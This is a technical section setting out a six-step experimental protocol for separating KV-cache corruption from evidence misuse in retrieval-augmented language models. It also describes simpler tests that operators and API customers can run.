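### A protocol for separating the causes

The following protocol is a synthesis of published designs. Nobody appears to have run all of it in a single study.

1. Save the exact tokens that the model receives, and confirm that they include the evidence. Use the same documents, prompt and decoding method in every run unless a step says otherwise.
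2. Store the cache without compression, reload it and check that it reproduces the normal answers.
3. With a clean cache, run each question without documents, then with a passage edited to support a different answer.
4. Return to the original passages. After the model has read them but before it reads the question, corrupt only the cached evidence. Begin with no corruption and increase it in small steps.
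5. Corrupt an equal number of positions in other passages in the same way.
6. Restore the clean cache and process the question again.

The first step is to rule out failures that occur before the model reads anything. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) found that splitting documents into pieces of 80 tokens and discarding very short pieces removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions. With five retrieved pieces, the answer reached the prompt for about 80% of questions, but only 37% of the model's answers were exactly right. Without the 80% figure, a tester could blame the model for errors on questions whose answers never reached the prompt.

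Asad and colleagues ran the second check on 50 held-out examples. The reloaded cache matched the normal run within floating-point tolerance every time, but with so few examples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even an uncompressed cache can be faulty. They used the 16-bit format bfloat16 because some values in models such as theirs are too large for float16, the other common 16-bit format, and storing them in float16 silently corrupts the cache. The check also can't detect a fault that affects both runs, but comparing some answers with those from separate software at full precision could help reveal one.

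The third step provides two reference points, similar to those Deng and colleagues used in their noise experiments. They are needed to interpret a result such as 30% accuracy under corruption. If the model scores 28% without documents and 70% with uncorrupted evidence, the corruption has removed nearly all the benefit of the evidence. If it scores 50% without documents, the corruption has also damaged its ability to answer from its weights.

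The noise level must change in small steps because recall can collapse over a narrow range. Tests with random noise also give little information about the worst case. Hossain and colleagues describe a search that repeatedly adjusts an error of limited size to make it as harmful as possible. The control positions should exclude the attention sinks at the start of the prompt, because damage there could be unusually harmful.

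If the runs are repeatable, restoring every corrupted entry in the sixth step must bring back the original answer, so it mainly checks that the experiment works. For a fault that affects the whole cache, such as rounding, the tester learns more by restoring only the evidence and comparing the result with that of restoring an equal number of other positions. In either case, the tester has to process the question again, because the corruption may have spread to its keys and values.

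The possible results have different meanings:

| Passage edited, clean cache | Evidence corrupted | Other passages corrupted | Clean cache restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the edit | Answer changes | Little change | Answer returns | Corruption removed evidence that the model was using |
| No change | Little change | Little change | No change | The model was not using the evidence |
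| Answer follows the edit | Answer changes | Answer changes as often | Answer returns | The corruption disrupts the model generally |
| Answer follows the edit | Little change | Little change | No change | The corruption is too weak, or other tokens also carry the fact |
| Answer follows the edit | Answer changes | Either result | Answer does not return | Damage remains elsewhere, or the runs are not repeatable |

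These patterns are more reliable over many questions than for one answer. Fasolino ran identical prompts twice with low randomness, and only 88.4% of the answer pairs matched word for word. The tester should therefore repeat the clean run to measure how often answers change without any corruption. Scoring both correctness and faithfulness would also catch answers that stay correct but are no longer supported by the documents.

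An operator investigating one suspicious answer can use a shorter version. Suppose the live system answered "Sydney" to the opera house question and the operator saved its cache. The operator computes a new cache from the same tokens, preferably on another machine, and runs the question with each. If the model answers "Sydney" with the saved cache and "Copenhagen" with the new one, the saved cache was corrupted. If it answers "Sydney" with both, it probably misused intact evidence. Caches are too large to save for every request, so operators would have to save a sample or copy the suspicious answer's cache before the software reuses the memory.

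### Models reached only through an interface

Most customers of commercial models can't read or change the cache, but they can remove, replace or edit passages, as Jain and Vedam did with GPT-5.2 and Zhou and colleagues did with seven commercial models. They can also run questions without documents and have an observer model score the answers. These tests can show whether a system relies on its evidence. If it doesn't, it could be ignoring the passages or failing to read a corrupted cache.

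Customers can test indirectly for corruption in reused caches. Because prefix caching requires identical opening text, putting a new random code at the start of a prompt should force a fresh prefill. If answers from fresh prefills differed from one another on 2% of questions, but answers from reused caches differed from the fresh ones on 10%, the reused caches would be suspect, although the provider could also have caused the gap by sending the requests to different servers.

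This comparison would miss a fault that affects every request equally, such as rounding. If the model's weights are public, a customer can run the same prompts on a full-precision copy and compare the answers. A difference would show that the provider's system differs from the published model, but wouldn't reveal whether the cause is the cache, the weights or the way the system chooses tokens.
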